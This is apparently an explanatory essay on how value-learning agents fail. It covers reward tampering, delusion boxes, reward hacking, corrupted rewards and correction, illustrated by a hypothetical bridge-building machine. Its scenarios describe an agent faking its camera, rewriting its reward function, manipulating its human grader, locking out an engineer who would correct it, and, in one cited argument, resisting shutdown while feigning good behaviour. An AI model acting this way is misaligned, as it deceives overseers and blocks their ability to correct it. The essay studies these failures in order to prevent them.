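# Sensor tampering and quoted values: two ways a value-learning agent can miss what people value

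## Two ways an agent can miss what its designers value

Value learning is the project of building artificial agents that use evidence, such as people's choices, ratings and corrections, to learn what people value, and then act on what they learn. It appeals to researchers mostly because nobody knows how to write human values as a program. Such an agent can fail, for instance, by seeing too little evidence or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. It can also fail in two stranger ways, which more evidence would not obviously fix. It can corrupt the instruments that measure how well it is doing, or it can maximise something that merely stands for people's values, such as a label, a verdict or a recorded preference.

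### Rewards, utilities and plans

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, observes its surroundings, and receives a number, the reward, that signals how well it is doing. The reward function computes that number from what the agent observes or believes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function in this world is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it, and the reward is the result at a given step, such as 2 or −1. In the textbook description, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

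A utility function is a rule that ranks possible histories or states of the world. An agent uses it to choose between plans by predicting what would follow from each course of action, scoring each predicted future, and taking the course with the highest score. The same formula, such as the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks, can be a reward function or a utility function. It is a reward function when it scores events as they happen and the agent receives the result, and a utility function when the agent applies it to futures it is only considering.

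A value-learning agent starts out unsure which utility function is right. Daniel Dewey proposed a design for such an agent in 2011. According to the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading*, the agent assigns probabilities to many candidate utility functions and updates them based on what it has seen and done. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, weighting the candidates in each possible future by the probabilities it would assign them in that future.

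Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and that these affect how willing it is to take on new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Unlike someone learning a fact, such as how many moons Jupiter has, a value learner may well have a stake in what its designers turn out to want, because some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

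### A machine that should build a bridge

Suppose a company sets a machine to build a bridge over a river. A camera points at the site. The reward function takes the camera's picture as its input and outputs 10 if the picture shows a bridge, 0 if it does not. The reward function has to learn what counts as a bridge, and for that the company employs a human grader, who visits the site and says whether the thing standing there is one. The machine has four plans, each with a cost in materials and effort:

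- build the bridge, at a cost of 4;
- put a screen showing a bridge in front of the camera, at a cost of 1;
- rewrite the reward function so that it outputs 100, also at a cost of 1;
- lay a plank across the water and persuade the grader to call it a bridge, so that the reward function learns to count planks, at a cost of 2.

Only the first plan produces a bridge. But a machine that maximizes reward minus cost will rank that plan last, because it scores building at 6, the plank at 8, the screen at 9 and the rewrite at 99.

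The designers can't fix this by raising the reward for bridges. At a reward of 1,000, building would net 996 and the screen 999, and a machine that can rewrite the reward function could simply write in a bigger number. The designers could instead make cheating harder by guarding the camera or encrypting the reward function, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect such defences to hold up indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find ways around most of them. They look for ways to change the agent's goal so that it would leave the camera alone even if nobody were guarding it.

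### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the word "Jim" to refer to a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the word itself. Confusing the two produces nonsense, since Jim the man has no letters. A more exact distinction that everyone would accept is hard to give, but this rough one is enough here.

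Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the distinction to agents in 2017. Suppose the formula that scores bridges is stored in a part of the machine called the utility module. An agent that maximises "the function in the utility module", with the quotation marks, cares about whatever function the module ends up containing. It predicts what the module would output after each plan, and finds that after a rewrite the module would output 100. An agent that maximises the function itself, without the quotation marks, scores each predicted future with the current formula. That formula gives 0 to a future with a rewritten module and an empty riverbank. After subtracting 1 for the rewrite itself, the plan scores −1, compared with 6 for building. The second kind of agent is called an observation-utility agent.

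Demski thought that an agent could make the same mistake with human values. We have some idea of how to make a machine maximise "human values", meaning whatever its records or its grader label as human values, but we know less about how to make it maximise the values themselves. "Quoted values" are whatever someone has recorded, reported or judged to be human values, when a machine wrongly takes these as its goal instead of the actual values.

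The wording comes from a critical reply to Demski by Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher. Turner argued that nobody needs a fancy philosophical framework to stop an agent "hacking its sensors or maximizing the quotation of our values". His reasons were that trained agents need not aim at reward at all and that skilful training can give them good values directly.

The analogy with quotation is loose. "The function in the utility module" is a description, more like "the mayor of Paris" than like a word in quotation marks, and it refers to a different function when the module's contents change. Similarly, an assistant whose job is to please whoever is mayor could succeed by getting an easily pleased person elected. Demski himself came to claim little for the analogy. In a footnote to *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it acts on, Demski and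 Garrabrant (2019) say that it might be useful to treat the problem as a use/mention violation, but that doing so does not obviously point to a solution. That seems right, because the distinction describes the mistake well but doesn't show how to build an agent that avoids it.

An agent can also aim at quoted values without tampering with its instruments. A machine that cares only about the grader's verdict will build good bridges, and corrupt nothing, as long as that is the easiest way to get the verdict. During that time, its designers would have no complaint and no warning. The plank plan involves both failures, because the machine aims at the grader's verdict and gets it by tampering with the grader.

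### Sorting the three dishonest plans

Everitt and Hutter classify tampering by which part of the scoring process the agent interferes with. In input tampering, the agent corrupts its sensors, or what is in front of them, so that the observations look good. Their example, a picture glued in front of a camera, is nearly the same as the screen plan. In reward-function tampering, the agent alters the component that computes the reward. In feedback tampering, it influences the people or data from which the reward function learns, as when the machine persuades the grader.

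Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is to stop an agent from corrupting its own reward function. His 2018 follow-up, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, ties this to standard reinforcement learners, which predict the reward they will get and so have an incentive to hack whatever system supplies it. He calls the problem easy because it has a solution, at least in theory, which is to have the agent judge plans by its current function, as the observation-utility agent does. The hard problem arises when the designers have no such function to install, because the values are in people's heads and the agent has to learn them from those people. The agent may then find it easier to change the people than to satisfy them.

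In a later online comment, Everitt matched reward-function tampering to Demski's easy problem and feedback tampering to the hard one, but he could not fit input tampering into the distinction. In the bridge machine example, an agent that judges plans by its present function can still choose the screen, because the function takes pictures as input and the picture would show a bridge, so the plan scores 9. The agent has not touched the function and nobody has misled the grader, so this is neither reward-function tampering nor feedback tampering. When a reader asked Demski about the case, he agreed that it was not quite the easy problem or the hard one, and suggested that it has an easy and a hard version of its own.

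| Plan | Cost | Reward | Reward minus cost | Bridge? | Kind of tampering (Everitt and Hutter) | Demski's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 4 | 10 | 6 | Yes | None | None |
| Screen before the camera | 1 | 10 | 9 | No | Input | Neither |
| Rewrite the reward function | 1 | 100 | 99 | No | Reward function | Easy |
| Persuade the grader | 2 | 10 | 8 | No | Feedback | Hard |

Wireheading is the general term for getting a high score by acting on the scoring process instead of the task. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami's *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019) traces the word to 1950s experiments in which an electrode in a rodent's brain stimulated "reward" directly. People who write about input tampering also often use the term "delusion box", from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, for an arrangement that lets an agent alter its inputs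 however it likes.

Majha and colleagues also list some targets that the four plans leave out. The machine might overwrite the place in memory that holds the reward. If its reward depended on what it believes about the river, it might edit that belief or the routine that updates its beliefs. They point out that an agent has a reason to interfere with something only if its reward depends on that thing. If the bridge machine's reward came straight from the state of the river, with no camera in between, it would gain nothing from the screen. But they also note that rewards in the real world always depend on some observation, which the agent may be able to corrupt.

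### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is a broader notion than tampering. It covers any case in which pursuing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results by the true reward. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it what they describe as its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

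J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the functions rank the two policies in opposite orders. Let J₁ be the score the bridge machine receives and J₂ the score it would receive if only real bridges counted, both after subtracting costs. Building scores 6 on both. The screen scores 9 on J₁ and −1 on J₂, so the pair is hackable. It is hard for a stand-in to avoid this. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

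Much reward hacking involves no tampering. If the machine stacked some crates into a shape that the reward function scored as a bridge, it would be exploiting a flaw in the function without tampering with anything. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming. The distinction between gaming and tampering is somewhat blurry. Skalse and colleagues, who treat tampering as a special case of hacking, point out that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, provided the effects appeared in the state it scores. On that view, an agent that tampers without being penalised has also found a gap in the specification.

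Goodhart's law is more general still, and it applies to schools and governments as well as machines. When people or programs push hard on a measure that stands in for a goal, the measure tends to stop tracking the goal. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, two of which look relevant to the bridge. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal among ordinary options but fails among the extreme ones that a strong optimiser finds, such as a score of 99, which is far beyond anything bridge-building could produce. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal go together until someone acts on the measure directly. Umbrellas go with rain, for example, but opening one doesn't make it rain. Similarly, pictures of a bridge normally go with a real bridge, but that link breaks when the machine buys a screen to display them. Demski and Garrabrant do not settle whether wireheading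 and the manipulation of people belong to one of the four kinds, a fifth kind, or a separate category.

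## Tampering with the sensors

When the bridge machine puts a screen in front of its camera, the camera still works. It shows whatever is in front of it, and the reward function still outputs 10 for a picture of a bridge. Everitt and Hutter locate the tampering in the relation between the sensor's readings and the features of the world that matter for the task. Whoever designs a reward function assumes some such relation, for instance that the picture shows a bridge only when a bridge stands at the site. The relation can vary a little without harm. For example, a robot changes what its camera shows when it turns its head, but this isn't tampering. An agent tampers with its input when it changes the relation beyond the range that the designers intended.

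In symbols,

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the task-relevant state of the world at time t, Oₜ is the observation, and Θₜ covers whatever else determines how the state produces the observation. For the bridge machine, S is what stands at the river, and Θ includes the angle of the camera and anything blocking its view. Building changes S. The screen changes Θ and leaves S alone. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver, so that it appears to have arrived without moving, does the same. Because the definition turns on what the designers intended, an agent could not find the line between tampering and ordinary sensing by inspecting its own code.

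### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would tamper with their inputs if tampering were easy. They divide the world into an inner environment, which stands for everything outside the agent, and a delusion box, which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. One part of each action affects the inner environment in the ordinary way, and the other part is a program for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation o and the agent has installed the program d, the agent receives d(o). The initial program passes every observation through unchanged.

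Ring and Orseau compare four variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far and plans with unlimited computing power. The four differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get full reward if the box didn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two-thirds when r is 0.5 and about 91% when r is 0.9, so doing well at the real task only delays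 the switch.

The goal-seeking agent scores a single point when its observations match some goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose the shortest run of observations that would satisfy the goal takes one step, while honest work takes five. Using the box is then worth at least P/2 and honest work is worth 1/32, so the agent prefers the box whenever P exceeds 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to output something monotonous.

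The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal agent of this kind won't consistently use the box. They offer these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, and claim full proofs only where they have them. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It seems a poor fit for the bridge company, though, because a knowledge-seeker might study the river carefully but has no particular reason to build a bridge over it.

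An agent that has deluded itself can still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box gets full reward as long as its code stays intact, so under fairly mild conditions it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box. A bridge machine with a screen in place would likewise have a reason to stop people from taking the screen down.

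According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued, before the delusion box was introduced, that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They would believe it was really happening. Nozick thought we would have reason not to plug in for life, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. For example, we want to write the novel, not only to have the experience of writing it.

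The experience machine and the delusion box both replace an agent's inputs and leave the rest of the world unchanged, but the two cases differ in the decision to enter. Nozick's person has something to lose by plugging in, because they care about novels and friends. The reinforcement learner has no reason to refuse, because its utility depends only on its inputs. Its choice follows from the utility function it was given and is not evidence about what is worth wanting.

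The agent also doesn't have to be fooled. Unlike Nozick's person, who forgets the tank, the reinforcement learner can alter the reward and let all other information through. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, but note that their agent can still reason and learn about the world. "Delusion" fits the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker better, because they have to blind themselves. The argument applies even if none of these agents feels anything.

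### Scoring the world instead of the picture

A person who refuses to plug in decides based on their picture of the world, which includes the tank. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed building agents that choose in a similar way, using what he called a model-based utility function. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then applies its utility function to the modeled environment instead of to the observations, which serve only as evidence about the world.

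Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, illustrates this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife. He values both now, so he counts that future as bad. The example is a little off target, since the drug would change what he wants as well as what he perceives, but the same reasoning applies when only the input changes. Someone who wants a healthy heart knows that taping a normal reading over the heart monitor won't make their heart healthier.

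The same change reverses the bridge machine's choice between building the bridge and using the screen, because it changes which part of its prediction the machine scores. With or without the change, the machine predicts that after the screen plan the camera will show a bridge and the river will have none.

| Plan | Cost | Scoring the predicted picture | Scoring the modelled site |
|---|---|---|---|
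| Build | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Screen before the camera | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The machine leaves the camera alone because, by its own scoring, the screen is a waste of money, so nobody has to guard the camera or write a rule against screens.

An obvious objection is that the agent never sees the site itself. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, described AIXI as an agent that maximises bars on a display but cannot connect them to anything in the world, and proposed replacing its reward with a utility function. A reader replied that this only moves the difficulty, since a machine that has only sensory data must still tell real utility from apparent utility.

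One reason an agent may be able to tell a bridge from a picture of one is that it has its whole history to go on, including the fact that it put up a screen. Everitt and Hutter show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, then there is a reward function over whole histories that gives the agent no reason to tamper with its inputs. The function gives reward only while the agent has acted in that way. It would be useless in practice, because anyone who could write it could program the behaviour directly, but it shows that a history can contain enough information to tell the two apart. A belief about the world can't contain more information than the history behind it, so Hibbard's method is a convenient way of using the same information.

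A utility function that scores a machine's beliefs can go wrong when training changes how those beliefs are stored. Suppose the machine stores 90% confidence in a bridge as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that reads the first number would now favour the opposite behaviour, although neither the bridge nor the machine's confidence in it has changed. A machine that foresaw this might try to stop its model from changing, and so resist learning. Everitt and Hutter find that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will always choose its actions with its present model, provided that its utility function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

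### Rewards that may be corrupt

Hibbard's agent uses its observations as evidence, which helps only if the evidence is good enough. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what an agent can learn when its evidence about reward may be false. In their model, every state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent sees an observed reward

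R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where Cₛ is the corruption function for that state. In an honest state, Cₛ leaves the number alone. Their standard example is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. They measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start.

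Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, suppose a robot in a two-room house observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings may be correct, or they may be reversed, with the kitchen worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot sees the same numbers in both cases. If it spends 100 steps in the shower, it loses nothing if the readings are correct and 100 if they are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it loses 50 in either case, and no other plan has a better worst case. The proof pairs every possible world with one in which the rewards are reversed in this way.

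Few designers would accept that everything might be corrupt, so Everitt and colleagues make assumptions that help the agent: only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. In the worst case, both have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that nobody has certified as safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but it can't learn which states are corrupt. It therefore settles on a state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

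In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if a corrupt state shows too high a reward, the agent never gets evidence to the contrary. Suppose that two rooms each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and that at most one room is corrupt. The agent observes a reward of 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. The true rewards of the two rooms could then be (0, 1) if neither room is corrupt, (0, 0) if room 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if room 1 is corrupt. The agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt, so it still doesn't know whether room 2's true reward is 0 or 1.

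Now suppose that in each room the robot also gets a reading for the other room, as when someone in the kitchen tells it what standing in the shower is worth. Suppose it gets the readings (0, 1) in both rooms. If the true rewards were any other pair, both rooms would have given false readings. At most one room can do that, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

Two readings are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed about room 2, the robot could not tell which was correct. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that can reach every state. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it gets information about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case a majority vote must be right, so three states are enough when at most one is corrupt.

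Everitt and colleagues think that stories about many situations, or careful evaluations by a supervisor back in the laboratory, could plausibly meet this condition. Watching a person act is less reliable, because what the person does in one place mostly gives information about the states they can reach from there. Everitt and colleagues also construct a counterexample to some researchers' argument that an agent that learns from human behaviour is immune to corruption because it uses what it sees only as evidence. In the counterexample, the agent systematically misperceives the person's action in one state, concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays there.

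This suggests that the bridge company should also get reports on the river from a source the screen does not affect, such as a second camera downstream. However, the guarantee holds only while at most q sources are corrupt, and a machine that can buy one screen can buy more for the other cameras. Everitt and colleagues assume that the pattern of corruption is fixed and that the agent always receives an accurate signal about which state it is in. They leave open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box around itself.

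### When the model is wrong

Demski's easy version of the delusion box problem has a solution like Hibbard's, in which the agent's model of the world represents the box's contents as unreal. Such an agent won't plan to enter the box. If it wanders in by accident, it gets no credit for what it sees there, as long as it knows where it is. The hard version is to guarantee that the agent will avoid "generalized delusion boxes", situations that its model wrongly represents as real success, even though nobody can build a perfect model.

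Hibbard had conceded that his method needs an accurate model, but he thought that an agent without one would have more pressing problems. If he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair point about careless mistakes, but acting on a false belief about an I-beam or a pistol, unlike one about a screen, tends to go badly by the agent's own standards.

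A machine that overestimates the strength of a steel beam can learn from its mistake when the bridge collapses, but one that wrongly believes the bridge exists gives itself the highest score and has no reason to check.

Planning also tends to select for such mistakes. Suppose the machine's model gives a probability p that a bridge will stand at the site after the screen plan. The plan then scores 10p − 1, which is higher than the 6 for building the bridge once p exceeds 0.7. A model would have to be very bad to be that wrong about a simple screen. But if the machine compares a million easy plans and picks the one with the highest score, its model has to be that wrong about only one of them for the machine to pick it. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the literature and judged that wireheading was still unsolved for self-improving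 optimisers above a certain capacity, although many people thought otherwise.

More data of the same kind may not expose the mistake. If the machine has only seen the site through one camera, it could learn a model in which "the site" is whatever the camera shows. That model predicts every picture as accurately as a model that contains a river, a camera and the space between them. By that definition of "the site", the screen plan does put a bridge there, so the model-based score goes back up to 9.

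Everitt and Hutter attach conditions to Hibbard's method. The utility function has to read the model's beliefs correctly, which raises the separate problem of matching a machine's concepts to human ones. The agent's observations also have to reveal, at least sometimes, how the task is really going, because a model trained to predict observations learns to track this only if doing so improves its predictions. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Tracking the real diamonds still helps its model predict observations, since the agent sees them clearly at first and can clear the lens later. It would not help if the lens were permanently covered from the start.

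Another protection is to search less hard for the highest score. Everitt and colleagues study a "quantilising" agent, which explores, lists the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and picks one at random. Under their helpful assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a well-chosen threshold keeps the agent's long-run regret to about 0.06 per step. They also tested agents in a small grid world with four good tiles, worth 0.9 each, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, the same agent's true reward fell to 0.05.

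The method therefore depends on good outcomes outnumbering corrupt ones among the high-scoring outcomes. That is not obviously true at the river, where there may be many more ways to fake a picture of a bridge than to build a real one.

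## Maximising the output of a reward function, or what it measures

A bridge machine that scores the modelled river instead of the camera's picture gains nothing from the screen, but it may still gain from rewriting its reward function. Suppose the function reads the machine's model of the site, and the machine chooses plans by predicting how much reward it will receive. After a rewrite, the function would output 100 whatever the model contained, so the rewrite still scores 99 and building still scores 6. Better inputs don't generally help here because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, the old function can't penalise the rewrite once a new function has replaced it.

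### Why predicting reward leads to rewriting

A reward maximiser uses its present reward function only to predict the rewards it will get later. If a plan would change the function, the predicted rewards change too, and a machine that understands its own hardware will predict them more accurately than one that doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how such an agent could come to tamper with its reward. A simple agent may only associate high rewards with actions that satisfy people, but an agent that knows how it works may notice that a high number appeared at a certain place in memory each time it succeeded. It could then get the same number by writing to that place, which is less work than completing a task such as building a bridge.

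Like the screen, the rewritten function gives the machine something to protect. If the machine receives its reward daily, it gets 100 a day from the rewritten function instead of the 10 it would get for an honestly built bridge, so an engineer who restores the old function reduces its reward by 90 a day. *Superintelligent Agents* argues that a capable reward maximiser would therefore try to stop people from switching it off, and might earn reward honestly beforehand only to avoid suspicion. This argument applies only to agents that plan for reward.

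### Dewey's alternative

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that maximising reward does not match any human goal, so very intelligent agents built this way would often work against us. He compared the reward maximiser with two other designs, drawing on earlier work by Nick Hay.

All three designs consider complete histories. A history h lists every action and observation from the agent's first step to some final step m. At step k, the agent knows the past and is considering an action a. It assigns each history a probability, P(h | past, a), of coming about if it takes that action. In slightly simplified notation, the reward maximiser gives the action the score

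Σₕ P(h | past, a) · (rₖ + … + rₘ).

The terms rₖ to rₘ are the rewards the agent receives in its observations from now until the end. For each history, the agent adds up these rewards and multiplies the total by the history's probability. It then sums the results over all histories (the Σₕ) and takes the action with the highest sum.

The observation-utility maximiser replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U:

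Σₕ P(h | past, a) · U(h).

The two formulas look almost the same, but a reward is an event inside the history. Something in the world has to produce it, and the agent may find an easier way to do that than the designers had in mind. U(h), by contrast, is a number the agent works out now, while it is only considering h, so the rewrite scores only −1. The design therefore solves Demski's easy problem without the designers having to penalise the agent for touching the function or make it believe that it can't.

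Some early readers of Dewey's paper objected that any real machine must have one part that calculates U and another that picks the action with the highest result, so it is still maximising the output of a component. That is true in a sense, but the second part compares plans by the values the first part gives them now, not by how much they would raise the values it gives later. Suppose someone choosing a house could take a pill that would make them delighted with any house. They have no reason to take it if they choose by their present taste, but if they choose by how delighted they expect to be, they should take it and buy the cheapest house on the market.

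### Two separate repairs

Judging by the present function does nothing about the screen if that function still reads the camera's pictures. The choice of what the function reads and the choice of whose verdict counts are independent, so there are four possible machines:

| How the machine chooses | What the function reads | Build | Screen | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future reward | Camera picture | 6 | 9 | 99 |
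| Predicts future reward | Modelled site | 6 | −1 | 99 |
| Applies its present function | Camera picture | 6 | 9 | −1 |
| Applies its present function | Modelled site | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Only the last machine builds the bridge.

Calling an agent an "observation-utility maximiser" guarantees very little about it, since, as Dewey notes, any agent can be written as one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show how. For any rule for choosing actions, however foolish, they define a utility function that takes its maximum value whenever the latest action is the one the rule prescribes. An agent that follows the rule therefore maximises that function.

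The recipe also covers the reward maximiser. If U(h) is defined as rₖ + … + rₘ, Dewey's first two formulas are the same, and the machine again rewrites its reward function to get 99.

This distinction matters in an example from Everitt and colleagues, where an agent plays chess through a text interface and its utility is the reward the interface sends. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it uses its current function to evaluate the consequences it foresees, it declines, because a future self that was content with any position would win fewer games. But their theorem about such agents does not rule out altering the chess program to send high rewards for lost games. The agent would then be protecting its goal of receiving reward while corrupting the reward. The bridge machine is therefore kept from tampering by a U that depends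 on the river and not on the number in the reward module.

### Several candidate utility functions

Dewey's third design is the value learner, for designers who don't know which U to install. It scores an action as

Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

The new term, P(U | h), is the probability that U is the right function, given the history h. The agent scores each history with every candidate function and averages the scores, weighted by these probabilities.

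The history in P(U | h) includes the future. If it didn't, the agent would have no reason to learn. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. A drone that guesses can expect 0.5. If it checks first, it will know the right function by the time it delivers, so it can expect 0.9. But if it judged the plan by its current mixture of functions, either destination would look worth 0.5 even after checking. The plan would then score 0.4, less than guessing, so the drone would never check.

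The whole inner sum, Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h), depends only on h, so we can call it V(h). The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with V as its utility function, even though its goal seems to change. *Value learners & wireheading* criticises the approach on these grounds, because trying to update a utility function on the basis of a history just gives you a utility function of histories. The learner has no more reason to rewrite its stored probabilities than the observation-utility maximiser has to rewrite U, but its designers have to decide in advance how every possible history bears on every candidate utility function. Dewey himself says that a value learner can maximise an initially unknown function only if we tell it what counts as evidence. If a grader's judgement counts as evidence even after the machine has persuaded the grader, the machine may have a reason to persuade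 them, which is Demski's hard problem.

### Current-reward-function optimisation

Everitt and Hutter study the same idea in reinforcement learning. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent simulate the future and score it with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimisation.

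Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ for the reward function installed at that time. An ordinary reward maximiser at time k adds up

R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over all later times t, so it scores each future state by whatever function will be installed then. An agent that uses its current function adds up

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

instead. Only the subscript has changed, but Θₖ was already in place before the agent chose its action, so nothing it does now can alter it.

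Everitt and Hutter draw a causal influence diagram to find out what else such an agent might have an incentive to influence. The diagram has a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but a chain doesn't prove that one exists.

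The ordinary bridge machine's action today can affect tomorrow's reward by changing the state of the river, which the company is happy with. The action can also affect that reward by changing tomorrow's reward function, and the machine exploits this when it rewrites the function. If the machine scores everything with today's function, tomorrow's function no longer affects the reward.

A longer causal chain can remain. Tomorrow's reward function will determine what the machine does tomorrow. Those actions will affect the river, which today's function scores. Some agents take this chain into account when they plan and others don't, and the two kinds respond very differently to people who want to correct them.

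### Accepting correction

Suppose the company realises that it installed the wrong function. It wants a bridge that can carry lorries, but the function gives 10 for any bridge. An engineer will come tonight to install a corrected version, and building starts tomorrow. A footbridge costs 4 and a road bridge costs 8. The machine could lock the engineer out, at a cost of 1.

There is also a leak in the roof. If nobody covers the computer, water will damage the reward function and the machine will build nothing. A tarpaulin costs 1. Taking the engineer and the leak as separate cases, and scoring everything by today's function, the machine's choices look like this:

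| Today's choice | If it plans for the change | If it ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Let the engineer in | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Lock the engineer out | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
| Leave the leak alone | 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Buy the tarpaulin | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |

A machine that plans for the change locks the engineer out, because once corrected it would spend 8 on a road bridge that today's function values no more than a footbridge. The other machine plans as though it will go on pursuing today's goal whatever happens to the function, so it has no reason to pay for a lock. The next day it has the new function and builds the road bridge. But it is indifferent to being corrected, so if letting the engineer in meant spending 1 to open a gate, it would leave the gate shut. The same planning assumption leads it to let the water ruin its computer.

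Everitt and Hutter find the same split in a version of their rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the function, and stepping on other squares, the switches, changes it directly. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and collecting both. An agent that uses its current function and plans for changes avoids both the user and the switches, and gathers rocks. One that ignores future changes does not avoid the user or touch the switches, and gathers diamonds as intended. Such an agent can plan wastefully, though, since it may push rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out when its function changes.

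The locked door is an example of goal preservation. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to keep its goals, because they are more likely to come about if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and colleagues formalised this by proving that if an agent foresees how modifying itself will affect its later actions, and judges the results by its present utility function, then every modification it chooses leaves it acting optimally by that function. Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties at random.

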